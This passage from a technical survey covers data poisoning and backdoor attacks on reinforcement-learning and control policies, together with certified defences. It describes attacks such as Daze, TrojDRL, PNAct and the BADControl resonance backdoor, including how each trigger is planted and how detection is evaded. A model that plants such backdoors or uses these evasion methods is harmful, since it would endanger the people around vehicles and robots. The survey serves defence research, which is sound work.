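*Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) gives less weight to records whose actions have no distinctive consequences. When several kinds of errors occurred together, it lost 6.8 and 9.8 percentage points on two robot benchmarks, compared with 12.9 and 17.8 for ordinary training. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20% to 40% of the recorded actions with random ones. Its method performed best at every corruption level on a cube task, but on a maze task it overtook an existing method only at 40%. No attacker chose the errors in either paper's tests,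 so the results are evidence about faulty logging and careless operators rather than sabotage.

### Training against an attacker who knows the defence

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* does test its defence against attackers trained to defeat it, though in a different setting. Its learner is a transformer that chooses each action based on the history of its recent actions and rewards, without changing its parameters. The attacker falsifies rewards in that history while the learner is in use. During training, a population of attackers learns to reduce the learner's true reward, while the transformer learns to find the best action from the poisoned history.

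In the main test, each method chose 500 times among five options with unknown average rewards, with 40% of the steps open to poisoning. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. The adversarially trained transformer had a regret of 24.2 against attackers trained to defeat it. The same transformer without adversarial training had a regret of 63.6, and a classical algorithm designed for corrupted rewards had 86.0.

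That advantage disappeared when the attacker could also respond to the learner's past behaviour. In a longer training run, regret was 22.8 against attackers that followed a fixed rule and 88.1 against adaptive ones. Training against adaptive attackers reduced regret against them to 37.1, but raised regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3. In a small grid world, where higher scores are better, the defended learner scored 242 under attack and the undefended one 216. Without an attack, the defended learner scored 267 and the undefended one 307.

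Training with this method requires clean practice tasks and a source of optimal actions, and a designer with only one suspect dataset has neither. The results also depend on how strong an attacker the designer can train, whereas certified defences such as COPA and the method of Liu and colleagues give guarantees that hold for every change within a stated limit.

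## Computing a guaranteed return for a bounded amount of poisoning

Zhang et al. and Nika et al. prove how the loss grows with the corrupted share of the data, but only up to unstated constant factors, so a designer cannot use their results to calculate a number for a particular controller. A certificate gives such a number, for example the lowest return that any attacker could cause by altering up to r records.

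### Voting among separately trained policies

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented the first method for computing such certificates in offline reinforcement learning. The method divides the dataset into parts, trains one policy on each part, and has the policies vote on every action. A hash function assigns each trajectory to a part using only that trajectory's contents, so an attacker who adds or removes one trajectory affects only one policy. For Atari games, the hash function adds up all the pixel values in the trajectory and takes the remainder after division by the number of parts.

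Suppose 50 policies control a car, and in some state 34 vote to brake, 13 to steer left and 3 to steer right. If the attacker makes ten policies switch from braking to steering left, braking still wins by 24 votes to 23. Eleven switches would change the action. Apart from a small correction for ties, the number of changes that a vote tolerates is

K = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2, rounded down

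The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes into the altered trajectories. Wu and colleagues count a replaced trajectory as two changes, a removal and an addition, so a tolerance of ten changes covers five replacements.

A close vote gives little protection. In one example, six policies split three to three, and corrupting a single policy changes the action. Adding up the votes from the last seven steps gives 36 to 6, and corrupting any two policies then leaves the action unchanged. This works when the best action rarely changes from one step to the next, as in the game Freeway. In Breakout the best action often changes, and adding up votes over four steps cut one algorithm's average score from about 59 to 14.

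### From one action to a whole run

To bound the return, Wu and colleagues work out which actions an attacker could cause at each step. In the car example, braking is the only possible action up to a budget of 10. A budget of 11 adds steering left, and a budget of 16 adds steering right. The algorithm follows every possible action to the next state and repeats the calculation there, producing a tree of all the runs the attacker could cause. The lowest return in the tree is the guaranteed return.

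The vote requires a finite list of actions, because no motor torque would win if each policy proposed a slightly different one. The tree also requires a fixed starting state and a deterministic environment, so that each action leads to one known successor state. Certificates for single actions do not require a deterministic environment. Wu and colleagues suggest sampling the possible successors in a random environment, which would give a bound that holds with high probability.

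Because the tree can grow exponentially, they stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout, well short of full runs. Liu and colleagues report that the highest return COPA could certify was therefore 5 in Freeway and 2 in Breakout.

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies policies that several agents train together. When actions are continuous, it replaces the vote with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposed actions. A corrupted minority can shift the median only by a limited amount.

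### Limiting the influence of every record

Liu and colleagues avoid voting on torques and searching trees by adding noise during training. They use differential privacy, a standard originally meant to stop a published result from revealing any one person's data. At each training step, the algorithm

1. draws a small random batch of transitions;
2. computes the gradient for each transition and shortens it if it exceeds a set length;
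3. adds random noise, in proportion to that length, to the combined gradient;
4. updates the network's parameters.

Shortening the gradients limits the effect of any false record, however extreme, and the noise masks much of the remaining effect. Each batch holds about 32 of the 2 million transitions, so any one record also contributes to few updates. To protect against false trajectories, a variant limits the total change each trajectory can make to the parameters.

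Training twice on the same data now gives two different policies, so the guarantee concerns probabilities. If two datasets D and D′ differ in at most r records, then for every set S of policies

Pr[training on D gives a policy in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[training on D′ gives a policy in S] + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean that the r records have little influence. Let S be the policies that crash a car, and suppose that training on clean data produces one of them 1% of the time. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, training on poisoned data produces one at most 1.65 × 1% + 1%, or about 2.6%, of the time.

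Both ε and δ grow with r. Under the simplest rule, an algorithm with ε = 0.01 for one record has ε = 0.5 for 50 records and a δ about 65 times larger.

### The bound on expected return

Suppose the return always lies between 0 and b. The expected return J is then the area under the curve of the probability that the return exceeds t:

J = ∫ Pr[return > t] dt, for t from 0 to b

The privacy inequality applies at every t, because the return depends only on the policy and on an environment that the attacker has not changed. Adding up over all t gives J(clean) ≤ e^ε J(poisoned) + bδ, which rearranges to

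J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) (J(clean) − bδ)

If J(clean) = 90, b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed return is 0.607 × (90 − 1), or about 54. If these values of ε and δ cover 50 altered records, the same simple rule gives ε = 1 and δ of about 0.026 for 100 records, and the guaranteed return falls to about 32.

A more precise way of tracking the privacy loss, called Rényi differential privacy, replaces δ with a number α greater than 1. The bound can then be written as

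J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) J(clean) (J(clean)/b)^(1/(α−1))

Each α has its own ε, and the designer can use whichever pair gives the highest bound. With this Rényi accounting, a typical action in Freeway tolerated 33 altered trajectories at the lowest noise level, compared with fewer than one under standard accounting.

The designer also has to estimate J(clean). Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies and ran each one for ten episodes. If the resulting 500 returns were independent, 99.9% confidence would require a margin of up to 8.7 points on a scale of 100, which would lower the guarantee in the example from 54 to about 49. Their printed formula adds this margin but should subtract it. The returns are not fully independent, because each policy supplies ten of them. Treating only the 50 policies as independent would widen the margin to about 28 points and lower the guarantee to about 37.

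### Guarantees for single actions

The same inequality gives certificates for single actions. Let p₁ be the probability that a trained policy prefers the leading action in some state, and p₂ the probability that it prefers the runner-up. The leading action stays ahead after poisoning if

e^(−ε) (p₁ − δ) > e^ε p₂ + δ

With the same ε and δ, a lead of 90% to 10% passes this test (0.54 against 0.17), while a lead of 70% to 30% fails (0.42 against 0.50).

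An action-level certificate suits critical states, such as when a car must brake for a pedestrian. It guarantees that poisoning will not change the action, but the action may have been wrong to begin with. A policy-level certificate bounds expected return over the whole task but allows any individual action to change. Unlike the action-level certificate, it also covers continuous actions.

### How much poisoning the certificates cover

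Liu and colleagues compared their action-level certificates with COPA's, using 50 policies for each method. The results for DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, were:

| Game | Training | Average score without poisoning | Altered trajectories tolerated, average over steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Ordinary | 20.1 | No certificate |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
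| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | Ordinary | 385.4 | No certificate |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At similar scores, noisy training tolerated almost six times as many altered trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout.

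The improvement in guaranteed return looks much larger. Liu and colleagues report that performance falls by at most half with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The exact figure is 7.17% in Freeway, or about 70 of 976 trajectories, and 2.05% in Breakout, or about 75 of 3,648. COPA's figure probably refers to a different dataset, because 0.008% of 976 trajectories is less than one trajectory. COPA's bound also covers one shortened run, whereas the newer one covers expected return over full runs. The new method clearly covers more poisoning, but the ratio of about 900 between the two percentages is not a reliable measure of how much more.

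Even without poisoning, the return for the simulated robot Half Cheetah fell from 96.5 under ordinary training to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 as the noise level rose from 1 to 3.

At noise level 2, Liu and colleagues also attacked the policies, by replacing the rewards in some trajectories with random values or reversing their signs:

| Share of trajectories poisoned | Guaranteed return | Return with random rewards | Return with reversed rewards |
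|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

The measured returns are far above the guarantees. The gap may come partly from a loose bound and partly from weak attacks, since neither attack adapted to the defence or altered states or actions.

### What the guarantee means for a controller

J(clean) is the return after training on unaltered data. A company can measure it if it has trusted records today and is worried about poisoning when it retrains later. A designer whose only dataset may already contain false records can measure only J(poisoned). The privacy inequality then limits how much the poisoning could have lowered the return. With the earlier values of ε and δ, if the true expected return is 40, clean data could have given at most 1.65 × 40 + 1, or about 67.

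Action-level certificates are more useful for suspect data. If a vote on the suspect data tolerates ten changes, and the attacker made no more than ten, clean data would have led to the same action. In either case the designer must supply the limit on the number of changes, as with Kaminaga and Sasahara's method.

A guaranteed return does not guarantee stability. An expected return of 54 out of 100 could mean that every run scores 54, or that 54% of runs score 100 and the rest fail immediately. The expectation also averages over the randomness in training, so a particular trained policy may do worse than the guarantee. For the temperature plant, the usual return of −(x² + u²) has no lower limit, so the bound does not apply directly. A designer could instead award one point for each step within a degree of the target, but then a temperature two degrees off would score zero, the same as one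 that is diverging.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, certify stability instead. They assume the plant's equations combine known functions, such as x or sin(x), with unknown coefficients, which they estimate from recorded data. They then train a neural controller together with a second network that serves as a Lyapunov function. Like the energy of a damped pendulum, this function must be positive everywhere except at the target state and decrease as the closed loop evolves.

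A solver searches a bounded region for any state that violates these conditions, and a separate linear analysis covers the area nearest the target. If both checks pass, the target is stable, and the Lyapunov function can be used to find starting states from which the plant will return to the target. When the records contain bounded errors, the conditions must hold for every model consistent with the data. This method suits limited errors spread across the records, while the certificates of Liu and colleagues are better suited to a limited number of records with arbitrary contents. Hu, Liu and Wang demonstrate their method on numerical examples.

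### Other routes to a certificate

*Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) notes that no differentially private training method for reinforcement learning is yet as versatile and effective as the standard one for supervised learning.

In *PrivORL*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the dataset private, rather than the training, by generating synthetic transitions and trajectories under differential privacy. Their aim is confidentiality, but any policy trained only on the synthetic data inherits the privacy guarantee, so the same return bound would apply. The bound would not cover poisoning of the public datasets on which they first train the generator.

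Sosnin et al., in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, leave the training algorithm unchanged, which avoids the loss of performance from added noise. They calculate a set that contains every parameter value that training could produce under the attack, then bound the model's worst behaviour over that set. Their tests include autonomous driving data, but the method certifies a trained model's outputs, not the return of a closed loop.

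An attacker may also observe a system as it learns and adjust the poison in response. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) provides certificates for this case, but so far only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) trains language models on separate parts of the data and combines the models. It certifies an agent's choice of software tools with 0.5% of the training data poisoned. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, the defence reduced the attackers' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

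*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers an attacker who alters both the training data and the input during use, as a backdoor attack requires. The method adds noise at both stages and combines their effects in one certificate. It uses the smallest valid δ for every ε, which gives tighter bounds than Rényi accounting. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. The method would need a further step to cover a controller, because a controller's actions affect its later inputs, and an attacker could add a trigger to those inputs.

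## Finding and preventing hidden triggers

Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor, because they do not include the trigger. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, trained a policy to drive a simulated racing car by imitating recorded driving. They added a small red square to 5% of the images in which the driver accelerated (2.31% of all images) and left the recorded actions unchanged. This policy scored 839 on average, compared with 841 for a policy trained on clean images. But when the red square appeared, it accelerated 96% of the time, while the clean policy did so 31% of the time.

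A test that includes the trigger can still miss the problem if it measures only the score. When the square appeared 100 times at random moments, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. When it appeared 100 times at moments when the policy would almost certainly have chosen another action, the average fell to about −4,700, with wide variation between runs. The timing matters because accelerating does little harm on a straight road but can take the car off the road when it should be turning into a bend.

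An attacker wants the policy to take a chosen action, the target action, in triggered states (success) and to perform well in ordinary states (stealth). These goals hardly conflict as long as the policy can distinguish the two kinds of state. Attackers usually alter the training task so that the policy with the highest return meets both goals, and normal training then optimises for them together.

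### From false rewards to a false simulator

TrojDRL, an attack that Kiourti and colleagues published in 2019, adds the trigger to a few observations during training and gives a fixed high reward when the policy responds with the target action. In the earlier example of the plant with modes B and C, switching from state A to B is worth 9 and switching to C is worth 7.2. For the trigger to cause a switch to C, the false reward for C must exceed the one for B by more than 1.8. A fixed amount may be too small in some states and large enough to be noticed in others. *SleeperNets* (2024) avoids this problem by setting each false reward after the episode has finished, according to what followed the action.

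A simulator often has no access to rewards. In February 2026, Rathbun and colleagues presented Daze, an attack that works without reading or changing them. The malicious simulator adds the trigger to a small share of the states it returns. If the policy responds with the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger and carries out the action the policy then chooses. If the policy responds with any other action, the simulator carries out random actions for a while.

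Suppose the target action is a switch to C. When the trigger appears in state A and the policy chooses C, the simulator instead carries out the policy's ordinary choice, B, which is worth 9. When the policy chooses B, the simulator switches to B or C at random, which is worth the average of 9 and 7.2, or 8.1. Training therefore favors C as the response to the trigger. On the real plant, nothing replaces the chosen action, so the plant switches to C and the return drops to 7.2.

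The general proof follows the same reasoning. It assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy, which is true of most tasks that anyone would train a controller for. A policy that is optimal in the altered simulator must then always respond to the trigger with the target action, since any other response leads to random actions. And because such a policy never suffers the random actions, its behaviour in ordinary states is also optimal in an honest simulator. Real training only approximates an optimal policy, but in the experiments it came close enough:

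| Task | Target action taken when triggered | Ordinary return, poisoned | Ordinary return, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps, and the simulator carried out random actions in a further 0.2% to 2.3%. In four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3% of steps, success rates were between 97.6% and 99.9%. TrojDRL and *SleeperNets* did much worse than Daze on the first three tasks in the table, but both were designed for discrete actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had adapted them to continuous ones. The trigger in those three tasks was an extra number appended to the state, which no real sensor would supply.

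The other two tasks used depth-camera images and were also run on real robots. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot had to cross a junction without hitting another robot. In Waiter, a larger robot had to carry a ball to a table. Rathbun and colleagues trained both policies in simulation and then moved them to the robots, which completed their tasks when the trigger was absent. With the trigger, the first robot accelerated and crashed, and the second turned sharply left, crashed and dropped the ball. The success rates in the table come from simulation. The hardware evidence consists of demonstrations and velocity records from two runs of each task, so it is unclear how reliably the backdoor works on a real robot.

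### Other ways to plant a trigger

A physical trigger is harder to use when the robot has sensors that the attacker cannot influence. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a TurtleBot3 robot that navigates by camera and LiDAR, a laser distance sensor. A printed patch on the floor changes the camera image but not the measured distances, so the policy receives the trigger together with constantly changing distance readings. Training with varied patches instead of one fixed patch raised the attack's success rate on the real robot from 43.4% to 83.5%. Three earlier attacks had success rates between 21.3% and 57.0%. Without the patch, the poisoned policy reached its goal in 89.1% of runs and the clean policy in 91.1%, but the paper does not report the number of runs. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only alter training data, but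 their method also updates the policy directly, so the result applies best when the attacker is a company that trains policies for others.

Safe reinforcement learning tracks a safety cost alongside the reward and limits the average cost, but this does not rule out backdoors. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to imitate a safe policy in ordinary scenes and a reckless one when five vases stood in a particular arrangement. In one navigation task, the average cost was 24.9 in ordinary scenes, just below the limit of 25, and 48.1 with the vases in place. The reward also rose from 19.8 to 23.2, so an operator watching only the reward would have seen an improvement.

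An attacker may not need access to the data or the training. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker supplies an opponent for the policy to practise against, and influences training only through the opponent's legal moves. As a trigger, the opponent occasionally stands still for a few steps. If the policy responds with the target actions, the opponent starts losing on purpose, which raises the policy's reward. In three Atari games, with a trigger injection probability of 3%, the trigger worked 31% to 91% of the time.

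The harm also depends on how quickly the plant recovers. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, altered 5% of the records for the simulated robot Walker2d and trained a policy with the offline algorithm CQL. The return was 3,430 without the trigger, 452 when the trigger appeared every ten steps, and 3,166 when it appeared every twenty. The robot could apparently recover from a bad action if it had enough time before the next one.

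### A resonance as a backdoor

A neural network has enough parameters to store a separate response to a trigger such as a red square. A linear controller has only a few parameters, and its response to any signal is proportional to the signal's size. It can still have a hidden weakness, because the closed loop may greatly amplify signals at a particular frequency.

A gain of −2.1 on the temperature plant gives a closed-loop factor of −0.9. The loop is stable, and a constant disturbance of 0.1 moves the temperature by only 0.05, compared with 0.17 under the LQR gain. The gain of −2.1 would therefore look better in a test with constant disturbances. But if the disturbance changes sign at every step, the deviation builds up to 1, compared with 0.07 under the LQR gain. In plants with more states, such a resonance can occur at other frequencies.

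Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, show how small changes to recorded data can create a resonance of this kind. They attack LQR controllers and PID controllers, which are among the most common in industry. A PID controller adds up three terms, based on the current error e, its sum over time and its rate of change:

u(k) = K₁e(k) + K₂T Σe(i) + K₃(e(k) − e(k−1))/T

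where T is the sampling interval and the designer chooses the gains K₁, K₂ and K₃. Both designs in the study compute their gains from recorded inputs and outputs. The attacker looks for changes to those records that

maximise ‖G(K′)‖∞

where K′ is the controller that the designer computes from the altered records and G(K′) is the resulting closed loop. No entry may change by more than a set amount, only a chosen share of the entries may change, and the closed loop must remain stable. As in Russo and Proutiere's attack, the attacker has to solve one optimisation inside another, and needs a model of the vehicle to do so. The stability condition matters because a designer would discard an unstable controller at once. Nothing in the problem directly requires good ordinary driving, so that has to follow from keeping the changes small.

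The main test concerns adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Three simulated cars drive in a line, and the attacker, in the first, alternately brakes and accelerates at the resonant frequency. The second car has an unaltered cruise controller and copies this motion. The third car has the backdoored controller, which responds late and too strongly until the car hits the second one, while the attacker drives on.

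In one run at 72 km/h with a gap of 15 metres, a full cycle of braking and accelerating took about eleven seconds. When the attacker accelerated, the third car kept braking for a moment before speeding up, and it was still accelerating when the attacker braked again. It reached 100 km/h and struck the second car at a relative speed of about 19 km/h.

| Controller | Attacker's peak acceleration (m/s²) | Crashes without the backdoor | Crashes with the backdoor |
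|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.5 to 3.0 | 0% | 33.3% |
| PID | 3.5 to 5.0 | 0% | 100% |
| LQR | 0.5 to 3.0 | 0% | 77.8% |
| LQR | 3.5 to 5.0 | 0% | 100% |

These tests covered three speeds from 72 to 104 km/h and gaps of 15 and 20 metres. The manoeuvres that always caused a crash would be easy to notice on a real road, since 5 m/s² is about half the acceleration due to gravity. But the attacker did not have to drive precisely. Random errors of up to 0.6 m/s² did not change the number of crashes, and about 60% of them still happened with errors of up to 1 m/s².

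In the lane-keeping test, patches on the road distort the measured position of the lane centre, so a car passing over them at constant speed receives an oscillating measurement. Burbano and colleagues found the size of oscillation at which a car without the backdoor just touched the lane marking, then applied the same oscillation to the backdoored controllers. The car crossed the marking by 62% of its width (about 1.3 metres) under the backdoored PID controller and by 43% (about 0.9 metres) under the backdoored LQR controller. The figure for the clean controllers is 0% because the researchers chose the oscillation to make it so, and a larger one would have pushed those cars over the marking too.

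The attacker can achieve this with very small changes. The lane-keeping loop with a clean LQR controller had a peak amplification of 1. Changing 10% of the recorded entries, each by at most 0.1% of the largest value in the dataset, raised the peak to 2.5. Changing all of them by up to the same amount raised it to 5.0. (Another part of the paper gives the peak for the backdoored lane-keeping LQR as 1.9, without explaining the difference.)

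Burbano and colleagues also ran trials with two small robotic cars, one following the other at 1 m/s. The follower had a backdoored controller, and the leader varied its speed at the resonant frequency. The follower hit the leader in half of the trials with variations of 0.25 m/s, and in every trial with variations of 0.5 or 0.75 m/s. It never hit the leader with a clean controller. Each attack had only three runs. The researchers installed the backdoored controller themselves, so the trials confirm that the resonance works on hardware but do not test whether an attacker could poison a manufacturer's data.

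Burbano and colleagues tested whether an automated search could find the fault. They used Acero, a falsification tool that searches for driving manoeuvres that make an autonomous vehicle crash. Acero controlled the leading car in 30 runs per controller, totalling more than 15 hours each, and found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR controller. At every step, the tool chooses the throttle and brake that most reduce the time to a collision. The attack requires that time to increase for a while so that the following car builds up speed, and a step-by-step search is unlikely to find such a manoeuvre. The result is therefore stronger evidence about this kind of search than about testing in general. A search that included slow oscillations would have had a much better chance of finding the fault.

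### Checking and limiting the resonance

A designer can look for a resonance by calculating the closed loop's amplification at every frequency, or by applying small oscillations to the plant and measuring the response. An attacker cannot easily evade this check, because the attack only works if that amplification is large. However, Burbano and colleagues did not test the check as a detector.

The check must use the real plant or records that the designer trusts. Suppose altered records make the temperature plant's A look like 2.44 instead of 1.2. The LQR design then gives a gain of about −2.1. On the apparent plant, the closed-loop factor is 0.34 and the peak amplification looks harmless at about 1.5, but on the real plant the peak is about 10.

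A peak also does not have to be very high to be dangerous. The backdoored PID controller for cruise control had a peak of only about 1.5, yet the car crashed in every run with the stronger accelerations. Comparing the measured response with the one the designer intended is therefore safer than looking only for a high peak.

Regularisation might prevent the resonance from forming in the first place. For the PID controller, it adds the sum of the squared gains to the designer's loss, multiplied by a weight. The larger the weight, the smaller the gains, and the less the altered data can do. The effect on peak amplification, converted here from decibels, was as follows:

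| Application | Controller | Backdoored, no regularisation | Backdoored, best regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control | LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane keeping | PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping | LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Regularisation did not help the LQR controller in cruise control. In this design, the penalty applies to an intermediate quantity in the calculation and does not constrain the gain itself. As the penalty's weight grows, the gain approaches the certainty-equivalence gain for the same altered records. Regularisation can therefore remove a resonance that depends on the details of the direct design, but it can't correct a false model.

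Even the successful cases may look better than they should. The table gives the lowest peak over weights from 0.01 to 100, but a designer who did not know about the attack would have no reason to pick the weight that produced it. A heavily penalised PID controller also barely reacts to anything, and Burbano and colleagues do not report how well the regularised controllers drive.

Their other countermeasure limits the resonance itself. The designer chooses the gain K to

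minimise the cost on the recorded data

subject to ‖G‖∞ ≤ γ for every plant consistent with the records

where γ is the largest acceptable amplification and the consistent plants allow for changes of up to ε in every entry. The matrix S-lemma again makes this a problem that a solver can handle. If the solver finds a gain, the real loop's peak stays below γ whatever the attacker did within the limit.

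For the temperature plant, suppose the records are consistent with any A between 1.1 and 1.3, with B equal to 1, and the designer accepts a peak of at most 2. The closed-loop factor must then stay between −0.5 and 0.5 for all these plants, so the gain must lie between −1.6 and −0.8. The LQR gain of −0.79 is just outside this range, and moving it to −0.8 barely affects performance. The resonant gain of −2.1 is far outside the range.

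The guarantee applies to linear plants whose full state the designer can measure, and it requires a correct value of ε. There is little experimental evidence for the method so far. Burbano and colleagues state that the attacker could not cause crashes in several simulations with this design, but they present only one result in detail, a frequency plot for the LQR cruise controller. In that plot, the robust controller's response stays close to a clean controller's even after poisoning. They do not offer a robust version for PID controllers.

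### Finding and removing triggers in neural policies

A frequency response does not fully describe a nonlinear policy, and a trigger such as a red square has no frequency to search for. One alternative is to reconstruct the trigger. Guo and colleagues describe BIRD (Chen and colleagues, 2023) as a defence that looks for changes to the observation that lead to an unusually high estimated value. This makes sense against attacks such as TrojDRL, which attach false high rewards to the trigger.

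Other attacks leave no such sign. Guo and colleagues point out that their method does not poison rewards, so BIRD does not apply to it. Daze should be difficult to detect for the same reason. In the example with modes B and C, state A was worth 9 during training whether or not the trigger was present.

In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed cleaning the observations instead of searching for the trigger. Their method collects observations from an environment known to be free of triggers, finds the subspace in which they lie, and projects every later observation onto it before passing it to the policy. For example, suppose two thermometers always agree in normal use. If a trigger changes their readings to 1 and 3, the projection replaces both with 2, which removes the difference that would have activated the backdoor. Bharti and colleagues prove that the policy then performs almost as well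 as it would without a trigger, as long as the trigger lies outside the subspace of clean observations and the designer has enough of these observations.

Many of the triggers described above do not meet that condition. An opponent standing still or a particular arrangement of vases can occur in normal use. In a slow oscillation, each measurement is ordinary and only the sequence is suspicious. Rathbun and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which evasive triggers defeated both BIRD and the projection method. Both defences need clean data for comparison, which a user of a malicious simulator may not have.

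Further training on clean data is easier to arrange but may leave much of the backdoor in place. Liu and colleagues took a policy that had learned a backdoor from a malicious opponent and trained it for another 128,000 steps against normal opponents. The trigger's success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%, and activating it still cut the policy's score from 9.4 to 3.1. This is probably because normal opponents rarely present the trigger, so the training does little to correct the policy's response to it.

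The voting method of Wu and colleagues offers a guarantee that does not depend on what the trigger looks like, because its certificate for a single action applies to any observation the controller receives, including one that contains a trigger. However, the guarantee holds only if few trajectories are altered. In Freeway, the vote tolerated altered trajectories amounting to about 1% of the dataset, while an attacker who alters 2% to 5% of individual records could spread them over far more trajectories than that.

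### Knowing where data and simulators come from

Since none of these methods covers every kind of trigger, designers also need to control what enters the training process. Burbano and colleagues expect an attacker to reach a manufacturer's data through compromised loggers on test vehicles or through an outside supplier, and recommend auditing both. If the design is linear and the designer records who supplied each trajectory, the designer can also recompute the gain without each supplier's data in turn, which takes little computation, and investigate any supplier whose data change the frequency response sharply.

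Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators because engineers can read the code, but they warn that this is not infallible. Many simulators deliberately vary friction, lighting and other conditions so that policies will work on real robots, and a developer could hide a trigger and its random actions among these variations. Engineers could also run the same actions in a second, independently written simulator and look for steps where the results disagree. Daze interfered with roughly 1% to 3% of steps in the robot tasks, so even a short comparison should reveal some of these steps if the two simulators otherwise agree closely.

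Pretrained opponents and other third-party policies need the same scrutiny as training data. Liu and colleagues found that a malicious opponent could plant a backdoor in a policy even when that policy also trained against other opponents, so adding benign opponents is not enough. A clean training process also does not protect a controller from someone who edits its weights afterwards.

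## Protecting learned dynamics models and stored weights

A controller that plans with a world model can choose bad actions even if nobody has tampered with anything. The planner searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome, so it may pick actions that look best only because the model's predictions are wrong.

### How a planner exploits errors in its model

Suppose the temperature plant is 2 degrees too warm, and the planner wants the next temperature to be as close to the target as possible. It compares two plans, each consisting of a single input:

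| Input | Predicted next deviation | Real next deviation |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −4 | 0.1 | −1.6 |

The model's training data contained few examples of cooling as strong as −4, and the model underestimates its effect. The planner therefore picks −4 and leaves the plant 1.6 degrees too cold, when −2 would have left it 0.4 degrees too warm. An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the fault, because if 1% of the test transitions involve such strong cooling and the model is exact on the rest, its average error is 0.017. An error of 0.017 on every input would not have changed the planner's choice.

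*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this idea into a definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) on the real plant, but J(π′) > J(π) in the model

where J is the expected return. In the example, π applies −2 and π′ applies −4. The paper proves that if the set of possible policies is large enough, then apart from degenerate cases a model avoids exploitation only by ranking all of them exactly as the real plant does. A learned model is unlikely to meet that condition. The theorem does not imply that the loss will be large, though, and for a relaxed version of the definition the paper derives a safe planning horizon. Short horizons help because errors accumulate. With no input, a model that uses A = 1.25 instead of 1.2 is 4% off after one step and 50% off after ten.

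Searching longer can make the problem worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied a common planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around them, and repeats. On a simulated task of moving between two rooms through a door, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

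Tian and colleagues found that the model's predicted cost was hardly better than random guessing at separating good plans from bad ones, with an AUC of 0.51 (0.5 is random and 1 is perfect). Restricting actions to the range of the training data reduced failures from 52% to 37% on this task but did not reduce them on a robot-arm task, where the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. The problem was smaller in six of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that they tested, where the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems that earlier plans had solved.

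The remedy is a small network that takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions that should connect them. The planner then penalises plans whose actions do not match this estimate. This raised success on the two-room task from 39% to 76% and added only 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time across all the models. Some recorded positions disagreed with the camera images, which caused part of the original problem. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions gave 82% success.

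*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) retrains the world model on corrected versions of the planner's own trajectories. This gives the model data about the unusual states that the planner reaches, but it also adds fine-tuning data that an attacker might alter.

### Steering a world model through its fine-tuning data

Hu and colleagues designed an attack on such data, called SWAAP. It has two stages. In the first, the attacker looks for model parameters ψ that

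minimise J(ψ) + λL(ψ)

where J(ψ) is the real return of an agent that plans with the model, L(ψ) is the model's prediction error on real transitions, and λ sets the balance between them. The result is a model that predicts almost as well as the original but leads the planner to bad actions.

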